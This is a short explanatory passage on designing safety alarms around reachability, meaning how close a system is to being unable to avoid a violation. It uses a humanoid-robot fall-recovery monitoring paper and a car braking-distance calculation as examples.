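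An alarm that has to prevent a violation should therefore measure how close the system is to being unable to avoid one, not how strange the situation looks. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) does this for walking robots by estimating whether the robot can still recover from a push. Under the strongest pushes, a high-confidence warning came on average 0.58 s before the torso hit the ground. The paper proposes using that time to make the fall less harmful. Sometimes a late alarm only leaves time to reduce the harm, as with the car at 6 m, where full braking still lowers the impact speed.

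To prevent the crash, the alarm distance must include how far the car travels before the brakes act. If detection and response together take 0.3 s, a car moving at 10 m/s travels 3 m in that time, so the alarm must go off at least 13 m from the wall.
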